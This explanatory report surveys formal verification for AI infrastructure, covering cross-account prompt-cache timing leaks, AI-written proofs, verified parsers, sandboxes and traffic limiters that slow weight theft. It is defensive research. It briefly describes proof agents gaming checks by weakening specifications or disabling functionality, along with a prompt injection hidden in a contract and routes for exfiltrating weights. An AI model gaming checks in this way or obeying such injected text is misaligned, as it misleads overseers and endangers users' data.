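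NIST's database lists a 2025 flaw in vLLM, CVE-2025-62164, in which a malformed request could corrupt memory and crash the server. It also lists CVE-2025-32444, which could let attackers run their own code on servers that used an optional component for moving cached tokens between machines. A proof about pages and batches would not have prevented either flaw, because both were in code that interprets incoming data. Microsoft's verified parsers show that engineers can prove such code correct, but they would have to include it in the project from the start.

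### What response times reveal

Prefix sharing can leak information even if every page is correct. A server answers sooner when it already has the beginning of a prompt in its cache. If users share a cache, a fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated how many commercial services had this problem. In September and October 2024 they tested 17 providers, playing both victim and attacker. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent. The researchers compared the time to the first token for the attacker's prompt with that for an entirely new prompt. They collected 250 timings of each kind and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100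 million tries.

Researchers found caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, different accounts shared the cache for at least one model. OpenAI shared it for a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search, but not for the chat model they tested. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

A year later, Fahey repeated the test with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no sharing between accounts that contacted the providers directly. But many developers reach these providers through OpenRouter, a gateway that by default forwards all its customers' requests under its own account. The providers therefore treated OpenRouter's customers as one customer, and those customers shared caches. At Fireworks, the first token took 0.386 seconds on average if another OpenRouter user had already sent a prompt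 with the same beginning, and 0.428 seconds otherwise. Groq's replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, so timing was unnecessary, and they showed a hit rate of 100 percent across accounts. For OpenAI the rate was 4.8 percent. The sharing stopped when customers had OpenRouter use their own provider accounts.

Refinement cannot rule out these leaks, for the same reason that it did not give seL4 confidentiality. The simple server may pick any unfinished request next, so the fast server may pick based on what is in the cache, and the resulting order can leak text. *Vosti*, whose guarantee excludes timing and order, cites a 2025 attack called PromptPeek that reconstructed other users' prompts in this way.

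A partial remedy is to strengthen the second invariant so that two requests share a page only if they also belong to the same customer. This is easy to state and should be easy to prove, though the server would have to store common instructions once per customer. The theorem would have held at all three providers in Fahey's test, but OpenRouter's users would still have been exposed, because the providers treated them all as one customer. Fahey suggests that gateways pass on an identifier for each user. Even with separate caches, a busy server responds more slowly, so users can always learn something about the total load.

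### Proving each reply instead

The methods above prove the server's software correct once. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that instead attaches a cryptographic proof to each reply. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, and the proof shows that this model produced the reply. Users don't have to trust the server, its kernels or its compiler, because a faulty or tampered reply should fail the check.

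According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), using FlashProve to prove replies from a 400-billion-parameter model required about 72 times as much GPU time as producing them with vLLM. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. A proof of the server's software adds no work per reply, although Vosti's restrictions on kernels do slow the server down. FlashProve also cannot stop a compromised server from copying prompts or refusing to answer, so it would complement a verified server rather than replace it.

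### What Keystone has produced

Keystone has so far set out a goal and an argument. Writing in late 2026, Donaldson names paged attention, prefix caching and continuous batching as optimisations to verify, but reports no finished proofs or working server. In its funding call, ARIA asks for production-grade components with machine-checked proofs of their key properties.

Vosti's 65,000 lines of proof cover only determinism on a single GPU, for models without mixture-of-experts layers, and leave out the mathematics inside the kernels. Keystone's developers hope to go further by having AI write most of the proofs.

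## Proofs written by AI, and the specifications they depend on

Projects such as Keystone can plan on using AI-written proofs, even though language models still make mistakes, because a proof assistant rejects any incorrect proof. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models for this reason.

### How a model and a checker work together

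Suppose a routine copies the n numbers in array a to array b, one at a time from the front, and i counts the numbers copied so far. The specification requires b to end up with the numbers that a contained at the start. The work might go as follows:

1. The model reads the code and the specification and proposes the loop invariant i ≤ n.
2. The verifier confirms that this holds before and after every round, but reports that it does not imply the specification.
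3. The model adds another invariant: the first i numbers in b are the first i numbers that a contained at the start.
4. The verifier cannot confirm this, because a number in a may have changed before the routine reads it. If b begins one place after a in memory, copying (1, 2, 3) overwrites the 2 with a 1, and b ends up as (1, 1, 1).
5. The model adds the precondition that the arrays do not overlap, and the invariant that a has not changed. The proof succeeds.

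The verifier would have rejected any false invariant, but the last step also changed the theorem being proved. The model could instead have changed the routine to copy from the back when the arrays overlap. C's standard library has both kinds of function, memcpy and memmove, and only someone who knows how other code will call the routine can decide which is right.

Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) presents a tool that works this way for Dafny, the language of Amazon's authorization engine. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes a less demanding variant for C. A model proposes annotations about the memory a function uses, and a tool runs the function on memory states that satisfy the precondition. This quickly removes many bad annotations, but passing the tests does not prove that an annotation is correct.

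The checker can have bugs too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly made Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. Programmers have written Lean's core checker in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the groups that checked the 17-million-line proof used several checkers. Two of these come with proofs that they cannot accept a wrong proof. The same precautions make sense for software, especially if developers train models to get proofs past a checker.

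### Falling costs

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, when Anthropic's coding agent completed many complex steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that a proof about a blockchain's fee rules took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. Category Labs would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95 percent of that work. According to Inc. Russia, a research tool verified the messaging app Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, while a similar task had previously taken three people five months.

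Language models can also connect a proof about an algorithm to a proof about its code. *libshrincs* (2026) presents a C implementation of a one-time signature scheme, which is part of a larger scheme proposed for Bitcoin. One proof shows that the scheme, as specified, is secure, and another shows that the C code follows the same specification. Language models wrote most of both proofs under human guidance. People can therefore concentrate on checking that the definitions describe the intended scheme and that the theorem's security bound is strong enough to be useful.

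### The proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger project with the formal-methods company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

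The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with random inputs. Each library already had at least one fuzz harness, a short program that passes bytes to the library, for example to decode them as an image. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned 239 such entry points into theorems:

1. Engineers compile the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, the compiler adds checks that stop the program if it accesses memory illegally or does something undefined.
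2. Software combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes the theorem by hand.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, which Rocq checks.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent proves that instead.

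The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes. For each one, the program finishes normally, without memory errors or failed assertions, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places data in memory. The engineers could raise the limit, but the agent would have to repeat the proof. Some harnesses also test behaviour, for instance that decompressing compressed data returns the original, and in those cases the theorem includes that property too.

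The agents found hundreds of bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with almost 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination random testing would be unlikely to try. Another was in libexpat, a popular XML parser. Where an agent patched a library, the theorem holds only for the patched version, so users of the original code do not get the guarantee.

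A typical program had 18,000 processor instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). OpenNET also reports two results that go beyond the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof in Verus that the interpreter follows the rules of standard Python. On more than 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter gave the same result as standard Python 99.95 percent of the time, and the other 850 or so involved known edge cases.

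The project's models of the processor and operating system leave out threads, libraries that a program loads while running, and faulty hardware. Most servers use x86 or Arm processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions from the ones in the proofs.

### A deployed protocol and a one-person chip

Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project to verify about 1,200 lines of C that Linux already uses. This code carries out the handshake in the WireGuard VPN, in which two computers agree on encryption keys. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology funds the project. Galois will attempt the proof with established tools in Rocq, while the AI company Math, Inc. will use newer tools in Lean. Each has to prove that the code follows the protocol and is memory-safe.

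At the rate of the original seL4 proof, this would take almost three person-years. HighVoltage aims for days or weeks. Galois has not announced a result yet. If the attempt fails, the partners plan to document where the tools or the AI fell short. The project is a good test of the 1979 objection because nobody wrote this code with proof in mind.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports what one person achieved in five weeks with ordinary subscriptions to Claude. He directed five AI agents, which first spent most of that time on mathematical theorems. They then produced a compiler, a small operating system and a processor design in seven days. The strength of the evidence differs from layer to layer:

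| Layer | Evidence that it is correct |
|---|---|
| Routing schedule for a switching network, used on the chip | Proof in Lean |
| Compiler from a small language to a small instruction set | Proofs in Lean for its control constructs |
| Operating system and application code | Proofs in Lean |
| Circuit blocks generated from Lean, with 288 of the chip's 902 flip-flops | Proof in Lean up to the generated design |
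| The rest of the circuit, with 614 flip-flops | AI agents wrote it directly, without deriving it from a proof |
| Translation of the circuit description into logic gates | Automatic equivalence check |
| Manufactured chip | None yet, with delivery expected in May 2027 |

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit. The counts are for the design that Hickey submitted on August 10, 2026, and later revised. The equivalence check shows that the translation into gates preserved the design, but any mistake the agents made in the other 614 flip-flops is still there.

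Nobody read the proofs. Hickey spent about 37 hours on the project in the last five days, focusing on specifications and design decisions. He argues that verification now saves more work than it requires, since it lets one person direct fast but unreliable agents. His measurements support this only weakly. When he tried to measure the relative cost of verification, the result changed by a factor of 52 between runs, and he withdrew it. He is also a specialist who helped build a proof assistant, so others may not be able to repeat what he did.

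### Which of the four problems of scale remain

AI has helped most with the length of proofs. A proof of 600,000 lines is no great obstacle if a model writes it and a machine checks it, and an agent can revise the proof whenever the code changes. But generating so much text is still expensive. Lim and colleagues want to reduce this cost and reuse proofs for code that several libraries share. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of up to 200,000 lines as a lower-risk but still resource-intensive target for AI-assisted verification.

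The need for tools that handle real programming languages is also less of a problem. Anthropic and Theorem avoided the many dialects of C by working on compiled programs. Hickey's agents wrote their own software to read the project's circuit descriptions into Lean. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes software that reads a program in Rocq and generates the theorem that any valid translation into Lean must satisfy.

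Teams can also be smaller, but they still need an expert. Hickey worked alone, and none of the other projects in this section relied on people new to formal methods.

The limits of automatic algorithms have changed least. Solver instability still caused most of ProofWright's failures on GPU kernels. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model worked with a symbolic execution engine. The model found 13 of 21 known bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them. A model can sometimes avoid an impossible search by finding an invariant, as people did for the greatest-common-divisor function, but it doesn't make the search itself faster.

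### Theorems that are true but prove too little

If a specification requires only that a sorting routine's output be in ascending order, an empty list is enough to satisfy it. Adding requirements one by one shows how much is missing. For the input (3, 1, 2):

- If the output must also have the same length as the input, the routine can return (0, 0, 0).
- If every number in the output must also occur in the input, it can return (1, 1, 1).
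- If each number must occur exactly as often in the output as in the input, only (1, 2, 3) is left.

A checker would accept a proof for any of these specifications, and a model that wanted the easiest proof would choose the weakest one.

Weak specifications can also look impressive. *who watches the watchers* examines a zlib implementation in Lean with a theorem that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data under one gigabyte. This theorem alone would also hold for a "compressor" that leaves its input unchanged. The real implementation does compress, and 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory error in the verified code. They did find a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to make the implementation stop responding, which the specification had not ruled out.

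Contradictory assumptions also make a theorem trivially true. If a theorem assumes that a server's queue is empty and that the first message in the queue comes from an administrator, the theorem holds no matter what the server does.

Proof assistants also let people declare axioms, which the checker accepts without proof. For example, the announcement of a verification of SP1, which produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly, listed several unusual assumptions. These included that memory behaves consistently and that the connections between separately verified parts are correct. Reviewers at the Ethereum Foundation went through the code to record what its developers had proved and what they had only assumed. Such assumptions may well be true, but people who read a headline about a "verified" system will rarely know about them.

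An agent that may change the code can also make a proof easier by removing functionality. For example, an image decoder that rejects every image never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalized, logged and audited patches, and gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected. If the agent can prove that a patch changes the result only for inputs that used to cause a crash, the patch can't have disabled the decoder. Hickey has a similar rule for specifications, which forbids an agent from weakening a statement it is trying to prove.

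Lim and colleagues argue that the project's theorems are weak in a different way, because a fuzz harness usually calls a library in only one fixed sequence. They illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads once, asking for 64 bytes. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, it should get the remaining 24. The faulty code instead compares the request with the size of the whole stream and copies 40 bytes, reading 16 bytes past the end. The theorem that the harness never crashes is true, but an ordinary program that reads in two steps triggers the bug.

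### How to test a specification

As a remedy, Lim and colleagues propose a harness that interprets its input as a sequence of library calls. One input might mean "open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close", so a theorem about all inputs covers all such sequences. The harness has to exclude misuse, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash caused by misuse is the caller's fault. An AI agent extracts the rules for correct use from the code and documentation, and other agents write the harness and express the permitted order of calls in temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences of events. The researchers checked the results by hand and published harnesses for 29 libraries. They expect the proofs to be harder, because a proof must cover sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

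Mutation testing deliberately changes the code and checks whether it still satisfies the specification. If someone replaces a sorting routine with one that returns an empty list and the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak. Ji automated this method in a thesis at the University of Waterloo. When a changed program still satisfies the specification, the tool uses the project's ordinary tests to assess whether the gap in the specification was deliberate. The tool helped confirm 13 blind spots in the specification of one verified codebase and 21 in another.

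To rule out contradictory assumptions, engineers can prove that at least one state satisfies them all, much as Koska and colleagues did for their GPU programs. They can also compare a specification with a system people already trust, as in the Python experiment. Hickey's agents restate each long theorem in simpler terms, and Lean checks that the original implies the simpler version. Someone who reads the simpler version may miss part of what the agents proved, but will not think they proved more than they did. Many of these restatements are ordinary test cases turned into theorems.

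Verification can also reveal errors in the specification. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that contestants found errors in the library's specifications and documentation, such as a wrong result for one kind of shift operation, but no previously unknown memory-safety holes in the library.

A bug-finding experiment at Anthropic suggests that finding bugs through proofs depends heavily on knowing which properties to prove. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 older versions of four programs with 21 known logic bugs. The model wrote informal correctness proofs, which no checker examined, and submitted inputs to demonstrate any bugs it found. It found all 21 when the researchers told it which rule each bug broke, but only eight when it had to work out the rules from the code. Ordinary code review found 20 with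 the rules and 11 without. Later models recognized many of the older bugs from their training data, so the totals may be somewhat too high, but this would not explain the difference between the two conditions.

### Cheap proofs and the real world

Kleppmann predicts that cheaper proofs will make formal verification mainstream. He argues that most software has gone unverified because the bugs cost less than the proofs. He expects people eventually to stop reading AI-written code, just as they no longer read the machine code that compilers produce. He accepts that the difficulty will move to writing specifications, but thinks they are far quicker to write than proofs.

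New companies are betting that he is right. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded the startup &Truth, told *The New York Times* that the methods behind recent mathematical breakthroughs can also verify software. &Truth has raised $70 million and its competitor Harmonic has raised $295 million, according to Inc. Russia. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that with AI-written proofs, security may no longer depend on racing to fix each new vulnerability.

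Others doubt that anyone can write down everything that matters. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, said in Inc. Russia that his firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects by testing. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications can create a false sense of security. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about the technology but puts little trust in the label "verified", because people use the word for very different things.

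*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's Claude Code asked a model to describe one of the company's software kits in Lean, which led to 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus call this a good way to find bugs, but it does not prove that the kit is correct. A proof about a Lean description applies to the real code only if the two behave alike, and someone still has to choose which properties to prove and what to assume.

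Kleppmann's forecast about the cost of proofs is holding up well. His claim about specifications is plausible for a file format or an encryption routine, but harder to believe for a large system whose requirements nobody has written down. The largest project so far reused existing tests, which was a sensible way to prove useful things about 123 libraries but leaves open how fast people could write full specifications for them.

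### How far this carries over to accelerator code

The method used on open-source libraries would work almost unchanged on some of the ordinary code around an AI model. The programs that load model files and interpret requests process untrusted bytes, just as image decoders do, and a proof of memory safety would rule out overflows like those in llama.cpp. But model files often exceed a gigabyte, so a 64-megabyte limit would be too low for a whole file. Engineers could raise the limit or separate the code that reads the file's metadata from the code that copies the weights.

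For GPU kernels, the specification is easier to obtain than a model of the machine, since the PyTorch version usually provides the specification. Anthropic and Theorem could rely on a formal definition of RISC-V and ignore threads, but a proof about a GPU kernel has to account for threads and can't rely on a comparable definition, whether a person or an AI writes it.

Inference servers need work on both the formal model and the specification. The model must cover many activities running at once, and people would have to agree on what the server may reveal and when it must answer before an agent could write a proof.

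Caliptra is an open design for the root of trust in data-center chips. Anthropic's researchers found a flaw in its update process that could let the chip run unverified firmware, according to Help Net Security. This is a logic error, so a proof that the firmware has no run-time errors would not rule it out. AI tools are also starting to be used on circuits. Harmonic's proof-writing agent now supports Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and Inc. Russia reports that chip makers including NVIDIA are testing the agent. Hickey found no public tool in August 2026 that could translate Verilog in general into Lean, so his own chain of proofs relied on automatic equivalence checks from that point on.

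## Which components could be verified soon

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but people still have to choose which parts of the infrastructure to verify first. The experts and funders who have published their choices mostly favor small components that protect something valuable from attackers.

### What experts and funders have chosen

RAND published a report on this subject in June 2026. The report examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' discussion page about it, *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026).

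In July, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) published a wider ranking in *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed senior people in AI and security, then asked 14 workshop participants from industry, government and civil society to score possible priorities. Seven other experts judged how difficult each priority would be, and the researchers combined the two sets of scores into a measure of cost-effectiveness. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth by importance but was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. A library of security resources, specifications for red-teaming and incident response plans headed the cost-effectiveness list.

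The ranking reflects the views of a small group. It scores formal verification as a whole, grouping a 1,000-line traffic filter with a verified version of PyTorch, which would cost far more. One co-author also helped found a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents. The paper discloses that its recommendation on formal verification could help that company, and independent reviewers checked the recommendations with this in mind.

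Gekker and colleagues suggest specific projects that are more useful for choosing a target, including a proved limit on how much data a machine can upload, verified networks and hypervisors, and audit logs that provably record everything. They point out that a company running AI agents for its own staff has an easier problem than a cloud provider. It has less need to hide the agents' traffic from the data center's operator, so a verified component can inspect that traffic.

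RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centers applies similar ideas to a whole building. It divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with one-way data links and uses formally verified protocols wherever data crosses a boundary. Each component has only the features it needs. RAND says such a facility could be built today with proven technology, but only for users who can accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

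ARIA, which funds Keystone, has put £20 million into testing whether AI can make this kind of assurance practical. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered three to six teams roughly £2.5–3.5 million each, and a separate group of attackers £2–3 million. A typical team has two to four people and may spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. The team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the attackers try to break it for one week, and the team uses the last week to study the results and choose its next target. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs.

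The call gives six examples of suitable targets. Four are general: an SSH server, a TLS server, the control software for a WireGuard network and a proof checker. The other two are for AI: a runtime that confines AI agents, and an output path that forces every reply and tool call through a fixed series of checks. A proof about the output path would show that no output can skip a check, but not that the checks recognize harmful output.

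ARIA has since chosen eight projects, more than it expected in its call. According to its program page, *Safeguarded AI*, they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A second round of applications closed on October 31, 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

### Five tests for a candidate

The successes and failures so far suggest five criteria for choosing components to verify soon. The code should be small, because proofs grow faster than programs. Its interface should change slowly, so that the proof stays valid. The specification should be clear enough for people to agree on. The verifier needs the source code, so only the vendor could verify most GPU firmware. Finally, the security gain should be large enough to justify the work. ARIA's selection criteria are similar, but put more emphasis on whether anyone will use the result.

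The table applies these tests to eight kinds of component, starting with the most promising. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Component | Small code | Stable interface | Clear specification | Source available | Security gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way links and limits on outgoing traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if newly written | Large for model weights |
| Parsers of model files | Yes | Mostly | Yes for simple formats | Yes | Moderate to large |
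| Attestation checkers | Yes | Changes with new chips | Yes | Checker yes, chip firmware rarely | Large |
| Permission engines | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for each customer's rules | Some | Large |
| Key management for encrypted weights | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, if newly written | Large |
| Sandboxes for code run by agents | Small core possible | Mostly | Yes for isolation | Often | Large |
| GPU kernel libraries | Only single kernels | No | Yes, except for rounding | Some | Mostly better correctness |
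| Whole frameworks | No | No | No | Often | Large but out of reach |

Attestation checkers and key management are best considered together. A company can store its weights encrypted and have a separate service hold the key. The service should release the key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. The checker has to confirm that the signature on the machine's report is genuine, that the software's fingerprint is on the approved list, and that the report contains a random number the checker has just sent.

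A programmer could easily forget to check the random number, and the checker would still accept every healthy server and reject every forged signature. But an attacker could record a valid report from a server, compromise the server later and then present the old report. An attempt to prove that the code meets the three-part specification would fail, because the code accepts a report that does not answer the current challenge.

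The rest of a key service needs more thought because people have to decide who may change the approved list. One reasonable rule is that two employees must agree to each change. The service could check this rule for every possible sequence of requests, but it couldn't detect whether the two employees were colluding.

Of the candidates, permission engines have the most direct precedents, in Amazon's authorization engine and Cedar. Most of the remaining risk is in the rules that customers write, because a verified engine will still enforce a rule that lets every employee download a model's weights.

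Sandboxes matter more as agents write and run their own code. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a forum post addressed to philanthropists, warns that the requirements for old software are scattered across emails, bug reports and people's memories. One commenter on the post argues that this is much less of a problem if one chooses the right boundary. Nobody can write a full specification of Linux, but a sandbox can have a simple one: "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it". A real sandbox would also need rules about reading files and using the network.

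ARIA's proposed runtime for agents would give each agent unforgeable tokens for the files, tools and network addresses it may use. Suppose an agent has to summarize a contract that contains a hidden instruction to send it to a stranger. If the agent has a token for reading the file but none for the network, it cannot send the contract. An agent that needs both tokens still could, so the tokens have to be narrow. For example, a network token might permit email only to the person who asked for the summary.

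The work needed to verify a sandbox depends greatly on how much of its code has to be trusted. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for running small virtual machines, has 50,000 lines of code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists it as a candidate and assumes that the work grows with the square of the code's length, starting from 20 person-years for 10,000 lines. Firecracker, with five times as much code, would then take 25 times as much work, or 500 person-years without help from AI. The SeKVM team avoided this growth by moving everything essential into a small core.

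That formula already seems to overestimate the effort when AI does the work. It predicts about 600 person-years for the 55,000 lines of the compression library zlib, which is on the same list. Claude's proof about the Linux kernel's smaller version of zlib was only one part of a much larger project.

### A limit on outgoing traffic

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it through a connection limited to 1 megabit per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If every byte leaving the building has to pass through a limiter set to that rate, even a thief who controls all the servers inside would need that long.

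The specification fits on one line. For any two times t₁ and t₂, with t₁ earlier,

bytes sent between t₁ and t₂ ≤ r × (t₂ − t₁) + b,

where r is the permitted rate, here 125,000 bytes per second, and b is a small allowance for bursts.

The program that enforces the limit can be very simple. It keeps a number c, the current allowance, which grows by r every second until it reaches b. When a packet of n bytes arrives, the program checks whether n ≤ c. If so, it sends the packet and subtracts n from c. Otherwise the packet waits.

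The proof uses the invariant that c always lies between 0 and b. Between t₁ and t₂, the allowance grows by at most r × (t₂ − t₁) and shrinks by exactly the number of bytes sent, so

c at t₂ ≤ (c at t₁) + r × (t₂ − t₁) − bytes sent.

The allowance at t₁ is at most b and the allowance at t₂ is at least 0. Substituting these bounds and rearranging gives the specification. A limiter that blocked everything would also satisfy the specification, so there should be a second theorem that a waiting packet leaves as soon as the allowance is large enough.

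Neither theorem involves model weights, which is an advantage because a thief can encrypt the weights or hide them in ordinary-looking replies. Security software that has to recognize stolen data may miss them, but the limiter counts these bytes like any others.

The lowest workable limit depends on what the servers do. If a token of text takes about four bytes, 125,000 bytes per second can carry roughly 31,000 tokens per second, which would serve about 600 people at 50 tokens per second each, before network protocol overhead. That is plenty for a research group or a secure government facility but far too little for a popular chatbot, especially one that also produces images or video.

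At 1 gigabit per second, an attacker could send out the terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. Limiting each of 1,000 servers to 1 megabit per second doesn't help if the attacker controls all of them, because each can send a different thousandth of the weights. The limit has to apply to the facility's total outgoing traffic. A large provider might therefore keep most copies of its best model behind a few low-bandwidth connections, or limit the total data sent each month as well as the rate.

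A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could cut the 93 days to 23 by rounding the weights to 4 bits before sending them. The limiter only delays the theft, so someone has to notice it before the transfer finishes.

The proof also leaves several routes open:

- Another exit. A forgotten management network, a wireless device or a disk in someone's bag bypasses the limiter. The team has to establish separately that all traffic passes through it.
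- The clock. Computers sometimes set their clocks back slightly to correct them. If the program then subtracts the old time from the new one using unsigned numbers, the result wraps around to a huge value and the allowance refills at once. The proof would fail until the team either handled this case or assumed that the clock never runs backward.
- Timing. The limiter counts bytes, but the gaps between packets can also carry information. Sending packets of equal size at equal intervals would prevent this, at some cost in speed.
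- Small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key needs about a quarter of a millisecond. If the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, the limiter is no help.
- Copying the model by using it. A competitor can train another model on the replies. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem even for weights locked inside tamper-resistant hardware.

A one-way link is a stricter version of the same idea. It is usually an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so the receiving side cannot send anything back. A company could use one to deliver new weights to a secure room. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it has to add redundant data that lets the receiver repair errors. An inference service needs at least one outgoing path for its replies, and a limiter and a verified protocol would be most useful there.

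### Files that contain models

Developers routinely download models from strangers, and the first program to read such a file is a parser. The file format determines how much a proof about the parser can achieve.

For years, PyTorch models usually came as files in pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction calls a Python function by name. An attacker can therefore write a file that loads a working model and also runs a command on the victim's computer. A pickle loader proved functionally correct would still run that command, because the format requires it.

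By default, PyTorch now lets pickle files call only a short list of functions. This is a sensible repair, but the loader still interprets instructions from an untrusted file, and the safety of loading the file depends on everything those functions can do. In 2025 PyTorch's developers fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file run code even in restricted mode.

The safetensors format, from the AI company Hugging Face, leaves out the instructions. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of the header. The header, written in the text format JSON, lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers. For instance, a header entry might describe a matrix W of 16-bit numbers with four rows and two columns, stored in bytes 0 to 16 of the data.

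A parser for this format has a short specification. It accepts a file only if every tensor satisfies the following:

start ≤ end ≤ length of the data

end − start = (product of the dimensions) × (bytes per number)

The tensors must also fill the data without gaps or overlaps. The matrix W meets the second condition, because 16 − 0 = 4 × 2 × 2.

The multiplication is the dangerous step because it can overflow. Suppose a malicious header describes a matrix with 4,294,967,296 rows and as many columns. The true number of elements is 2⁶⁴, which wraps around to 0 in 64-bit arithmetic. A parser that doesn't check for overflow would calculate that the matrix needs no bytes, accept an empty piece of the file and pass the enormous shape on to code that relies on it. The official library, written in Rust, tests for this overflow. A proof would show that it does so for every header and that it accepts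 no other invalid combination of numbers.

Current tools could realistically verify this library, because its own logic is short and its format rarely changes. Reading the JSON takes more code than checking the numbers in it, so a team would also have to verify a JSON parser or include one in the trusted computing base. The size of the model hardly affects the proof, because the parser never needs to read the model's weights.

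Microsoft's Hyper-V uses verified parsers in production, generated by a tool called EverParse. A developer describes the input format, including conditions such as "this length must not exceed the space remaining". EverParse then generates C code and a proof that the code accepts exactly the inputs that fit the description and has no overflows or illegal memory accesses.

The proof also rules out a bug that a reviewer could easily miss. A virtual machine and Hyper-V can share the memory that holds a packet. If the parser read the packet's length once to check it and again to use it, a hostile virtual machine could change the length in between. EverParse's parsers provably read each byte at most once, so they use the same length value that they checked.

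EverParse is designed for binary formats, so it would suit GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, better than the JSON header of safetensors. A GGUF loader has to multiply and add many lengths and counts from the file, and llama.cpp's developers have had to fix the same kind of overflow more than once.

A model loaded with a safe parser can still be unsafe. Its weights may contain a hidden behaviour that someone trained into them, and some models come with their own Python code, which users run at their own risk.

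### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

Critics can fairly say that attackers will bypass whatever has been proved. ARIA's proofs are not meant to stop attacks that use phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that need no phishing, social engineering or compromised supplier, so even perfect software would not prevent most of the damage.

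This is a strong argument against verifying components at random, but a weaker one against verifying components meant to contain an attacker. A traffic limiter works equally well against a thief who guessed a password, bribed an employee or found a bug in the inference server. Likewise, a sandbox restricts an agent regardless of why the agent misbehaved. The argument applies more to proofs about parsers, since an attacker who cannot use a malicious file may send a convincing email instead.

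Cost-effectiveness is harder to judge because nobody has measured how much loss each approach prevents per pound spent. There is a good case for doing ordinary security work first. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 conventional controls against organized criminals and insiders, which a company could put in place within six to 12 months. A company without these controls would gain little from formally verifying its key service.

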